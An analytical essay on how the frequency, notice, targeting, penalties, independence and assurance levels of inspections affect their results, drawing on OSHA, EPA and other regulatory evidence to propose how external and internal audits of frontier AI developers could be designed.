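Yearly visits prevent about twice as much harm at a plant as visits every four years, but they take four times as many inspectors. If all plants are equally dangerous, those inspectors would prevent nearly twice as much harm by visiting four plants once every four years each instead of one plant every year. Fading attention is therefore a weaker argument for frequent visits than it seems. Moving a plant from four-yearly to yearly visits prevents more harm than adding three unvisited plants to the four-year rotation only if that plant causes about 2.6 times as much harm as each of the three.

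A credible expected penalty can keep deterring managers between inspections, so a larger fine could make up for less frequent inspection, but only if managers know about the fine and believe they could face it. The managers Thornton and colleagues surveyed usually underestimated fines.

The one-year half-life is a guess. An inspection's effect probably lasts longer for physical changes than for daily habits, so regulators should return soonest to workplaces where safety depends on habits.

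AI developers change their products much faster than a factory changes its presses. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so about three would appear between annual audits. If an audit's benefit halved with each release instead of each year, annual audits would cut harm by an average of 8% rather than 14%.

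Some findings stay valid longer than others. Gomez and colleagues expect tests of a model's behaviour to go out of date fastest, because people keep finding new ways round its safeguards. Access controls and monitoring systems change more slowly, and the rules about who can approve a release change slowest. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a timetable along these lines. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor whatever changes from day to day.

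Under the same proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse automatically once the conditions they depended on changed. This would give a developer something to lose between visits, if customers, insurers or regulators cared about the certificate. The rule would also tempt developers to describe a big change as a minor one, and Brundage and colleagues accept that the field has not agreed how large a change should trigger a new review.

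Automated monitoring mainly helps deterrence, by raising the chance of detecting a breach. It is less likely to hold managers' attention, since they can leave logs unread and get used to frequent alerts. A meeting with an auditor is harder to ignore, which is a reason to keep some visits even where software could collect the same facts.

### Whether to give notice

Surprise inspections are better for deterrence, because firms that know the date can behave well only on that day, as polluters near American air monitors apparently did. If inspections work by directing attention, advance notice can be useful, because people who prepare for an examination may find things nobody had looked for, as Anthropic did when it collected files for METR.

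OSHA's inspections of high-injury workplaces were unannounced and addressed safety broadly. On arrival, the inspector explained that the workplace had a relatively high injury rate, according to Johnson and colleagues. At the closing meeting, the inspector typically discussed the strengths and weaknesses of the employer's whole safety programme as well as any violations, which could draw a manager's attention to problems beyond those cited.

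An AI regulator could get the benefits of both attention and deterrence by announcing an audit without saying which records the auditors will sample. The developer would first search its own records and report what it found, and the auditors would then check records of their own choosing. Penalties would have to be lighter for problems the developer reported than for problems it concealed. Otherwise, the company's lawyers would have good reason to discourage the search.

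### Choosing where to inspect

One bad year could put a fairly safe workplace on the list for OSHA's lottery programme, and the workplace might have fixed the problem before an inspector arrived. Conversable Economist quotes estimates by Johnson and colleagues of what the same number of inspections could have achieved under other rules.

| Rule for choosing workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with OSHA's actual programme |
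|---|---|
| Most injuries over the previous four years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
| Largest benefit from inspection, as estimated by machine learning | 2.2 times as many |

The simple four-year rule achieves three-quarters of the extra benefit of the most sophisticated rule. Some of the gain may come from choosing larger workplaces, which have more injuries to prevent. The Regulatory Review reports that the best rule would have spared up to 16,000 workers an injury over the decade. Better targeting would be worth up to $850 million to society, according to the published abstract.

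These are estimates of what would have happened, and OSHA has not tested the rules in the field. But the benefits were similar when the researchers built their models only from the 2001–2006 target lists and applied them to the 2007–2010 lists, so OSHA could have made much the same choices with the data it had at the time.

Employers would probably adapt to a new rule for choosing which workplaces to inspect. If they know that a long record of injuries brings an inspector, they have a reason to prevent injuries but also to hide them. OSHA partly guarded against hiding by adding to its inspection lists some workplaces that had reported very low injury rates or had not replied to its survey. A machine-learning rule would be harder to game, but employers would also find it harder to see how to avoid an inspection, which weakens deterrence. Conversable Economist suggests keeping some random selection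 so that no firm can be sure of avoiding inspection.

Injury records are also a poor guide to hazards that have not yet hurt anyone. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) describes research at the University of Pennsylvania into other warning signs, such as financial trouble and violations of unrelated rules. The researchers had noticed that when OSHA targeted firms by injury rate, it inspected many that were obeying the rules and missed others that were exposing workers to serious dangers.

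This problem is worse for AI, where the most feared accidents have never happened. There are few enough frontier developers for a regulator to examine all of them, but it is hard to choose which models, teams and decisions to look at within each company. A refused request for access or a run of resignations among safety staff might be a better guide than the number of past incidents, though nobody has tested this.

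### Raising penalties step by step

Pointing out a hazard does little when managers already know about it and find it profitable not to fix it, so these cases need penalties. But a regulator that punishes every first lapse heavily also punishes firms that would have fixed the problem once someone pointed it out, and gives them a reason to hide the next one.

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed a pyramid of enforcement to deal with both careless and calculating firms. At the base, where most cases should end, the regulator tries to persuade the firm to comply. If the firm does not respond, the regulator issues a warning, then seeks fines, then prosecutes, and finally suspends or removes the firm's licence. The regulator moves back down the pyramid when the firm cooperates. It does not have to know in advance whether a firm was careless or calculating,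 because the firm's response to the mild early steps helps to show which it was.

Milder enforcement steps, such as warnings, depend on the harsher ones. OSHA's warning letters produced no measurable improvement, and neither did formal orders without fines at American paper mills. Persuasion probably works better when a firm knows what will follow if it refuses.

The EPA escalates in a similar way under the Clean Air Act. In their 2019 draft, Blundell and colleagues describe a large Texas oil refinery with a history of minor violations. In 2011 someone closed a valve that should have stayed open, and the leak released benzene and other pollutants. Regulators classed the refinery as a high-priority violator, a status that brings closer scrutiny and larger fines. When it had another minor release in 2012, they doubled the fine. The higher fines continued until the refinery made two investments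 in pollution control, and in 2013 it returned to normal scrutiny.

Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used past investment decisions to infer how costly plants found fines, inspections and high-priority status, then simulated a system without escalation. If total fines stayed the same, pollution damage would rise by 164%. To keep damage unchanged, regulators would have to collect 519% more in fines, about six times as much. Escalation reduces the fines needed because the threat of the next step encourages plants to invest before they reach it.

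A steeper scale might add little, because in the draft, raising fines faster for high-priority violators had only a small effect on long-run pollution. The draft also estimates how burdensome plants found parts of the system, expressed as equivalent fines. Being a high-priority violator was equivalent to a fine of $10,900 a quarter, on top of any actual fines. An inspection was equivalent to a fine of $8,200, and a typical investment to one of $480,000. At that rate, the status alone would take 11 years to become as burdensome as the investment, so plants must usually have had other reasons to invest, such as the larger fines.

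This is evidence about deterrence only if the model correctly describes how plants make decisions. It assumes that they weigh the cost of an investment against the trouble it will save them later. If high-priority status also drew senior managers' attention to a neglected problem, the model would count their response as part of the cost of the status. The 164% and 519% figures depend on the model because the EPA never tested removing escalation.

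Escalation suits AI developers less well in one respect, because the regulator responds mildly to a first failure. A refinery leak does limited damage, but the first serious failure of a very capable model might be impossible to undo. A regulator could start escalating much earlier, after a skipped test or a late incident report, and keep the power to impose its strongest sanction immediately in an emergency. The EU's powers come fairly close to this, whereas the fines in American state laws rise too little to matter to a large developer.

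### Who receives the findings

A report that stays within the safety team may change little, as Ocasio's theory suggests. Sending it to the directors also helps deterrence, since they will find it harder to plead ignorance in court after reading a written warning. Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators.

Internal audit is another way to reach the board. An internal audit team checks a company's own risk controls and reports directly to its directors, as is standard at listed companies and banks. Gomez and colleagues link the idea to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which already expects the results of such checks to reach the board. They see advantages in a team that combines a staff chief auditor with outside specialists, because the company could keep its most sensitive information with its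 own employees.

An internal audit team is well placed to find neglected hazards because it is at the company all year and should be able to see almost everything. It is much less useful against a hazard the company profits from, because the directors may read its report and accept the risk. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal auditors independent enough to reassure outsiders. Gomez and colleagues cite an earlier analysis predicting that it would be difficult to keep auditors independent at fast-moving companies run by their founders.

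Publishing the findings adds a reputational penalty for the company and may also influence its rivals, as OSHA's press releases did. But staff may speak less openly to an auditor whose notes could be published. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary, with a statement from the auditor that it is fair. They also expect companies to have a chance to fix problems before publication. This makes the publication date a useful deadline, because the company can improve what is reported by acting first.

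### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The attention and deterrence accounts both support using auditors who do not depend on the firm's goodwill, unlike those under Gujarat's old system. A lenient report gives managers no new information and no reason to worry.

Brundage and colleagues say that an AI auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but they do not think this is enough, because the auditor may still want to be hired or admitted again. They would ban lead auditors from owning shares in the developer and prevent an audit firm from relying too heavily on one client. In other industries, the usual warning level is when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's yearly fees. An auditor that specialises in frontier AI might have too few possible clients to stay below that. Brundage and colleagues wanted to see progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026, but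 the Illinois law passed in July still leaves developers to hire their own auditors.

Evaluators have also set their own minimum terms in a standard called AEF-1. As Brundage and colleagues describe it, evaluators should be free to choose their methods, their pay should not depend on the findings, and they should disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. They should also report any limits the developer placed on access and publication. Disclosure helps readers judge how far to trust a report, but it does not make the evaluator less dependent. Brundage and colleagues also propose that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors can. A refusal would then count against the company even if the auditor could not fine it.

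Governments could do some of the auditing themselves. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing systems in fields such as aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where risks were severe and uncertain, and where auditors needed sensitive information. Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that public bodies take a direct part in the most critical AI tests, especially those that require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public supervision could check governance, security and the results of routine tests.

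The study describes who does the auditing in each industry but, as it acknowledges, not how well the auditing works. It assumes that established systems broadly suit their circumstances. Even without that assumption, there is a good reason to involve public bodies. A private auditor can alert a company to a hazard, but normally only a public authority can order the company to deal with it or seek a fine.

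The main obstacle is a shortage of qualified people. Stein and colleagues estimate that a country with a large AI industry would need hundreds of public staff, and that examining a single threat might take up to a dozen auditors. They based their staffing estimate on a US industry with annual revenue of $25 billion. Anthropic's reported revenue alone is now more than twice that, though the number of audits needed may not have grown as fast.

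The shortage also makes it harder to prevent capture, in which auditors come to share the interests of the company they examine. An embedded evaluator may make friends at the company or hope for a job there. The US nuclear regulator rotates its resident inspectors, and Brundage and colleagues recommend a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, but both measures reduce the number of experts available at any time. Where a long wait is impractical, Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction.

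A second team could also repeat part of an audit with the same access, so that the first team knows someone may discover a lenient judgement. Ayres and Braithwaite instead proposed giving public interest groups the same information as the regulator and a seat in its negotiations. That would be difficult where the information could help someone steal a model or build a weapon, but one or two outsiders with security clearance might serve the same purpose.

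### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) according to how confident the auditor can be in the conclusions. They recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
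|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | Practice that differs from the documents, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | At least several months | Some of the model's inner workings, full safety documents, and staff from several departments | Problems outside the areas sampled, hidden training runs, and skilled fraud | $1 million or more |
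| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, training data, and internal messages about safety | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, computer hardware, and sites inspected at short notice | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

By these standards, METR's embedded team at Anthropic seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3, since it has broad access but cannot normally see how the models are designed. Transluce's six weeks at OpenAI are closer to AAL-1, at least in length.

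Even the cheapest of these audits would cost far more than an OSHA inspection, which cost the agency about $3,400 on average in the programme that Arnold Ventures describes. But $600,000 is about five minutes of Anthropic's reported revenue. The leading developers can easily afford auditors, though they may have trouble finding them.

The lower assurance levels suit the attention account, because an outsider who spends a few weeks with a system can notice a gap that busy staff have overlooked, without having to suspect anyone of lying. The higher levels matter more for deterrence because they raise the chance of catching a company that hides something. But an assurance level measures how much the auditor knows and doesn't determine what happens after the audit. An AAL-3 audit could establish beyond doubt that a developer was taking a serious risk and still leave the developer to decide what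 to do about it. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government buyers will insist on audits, which would attach a commercial penalty to a bad result. Some of this group work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing.

Companies may also learn to pass audits without becoming safer. In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue that fixed standards for AI can do harm, because they go out of date quickly and can make a company look safer than it is. Within a year, for example, ChatGPT got a new underlying model and the ability to interpret and produce images. In early 2023, programmers built software that let language models carry out plans with many steps, a use that earlier checks were not designed to cover. Manheim and colleagues want a permanent board to keep updating auditors' methods.

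Frequent updates to the tests fit the attention account, because a new question can make people check something they had not checked before. They make deterrence harder, since a regulator cannot fairly fine a company for breaking a rule that did not exist when the company acted. One solution would be for the law to set lasting duties, such as searching for hazards, reporting them honestly and correcting serious ones by a deadline, while the board revises the tests. The regulator could then fine a company for hiding a bad result, even if the test was only a month old.

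An audit can also draw effort away from risks outside its scope. This does not seem to have been a serious problem at American factories, since injuries that OSHA's rules don't cover also fell. AI developers may be more vulnerable, because the specialists who answer auditors' questions about biological weapons or hacking may be the ones who would otherwise look for dangers nobody has listed. Brundage and colleagues warn that a narrow scope can let a company technically keep its promises while critical risks go unexamined, and they want auditors to be free to widen their enquiries during the audit. A contract could make this practical by reserving perhaps a fifth of the auditors' time for subjects they choose after they arrive.
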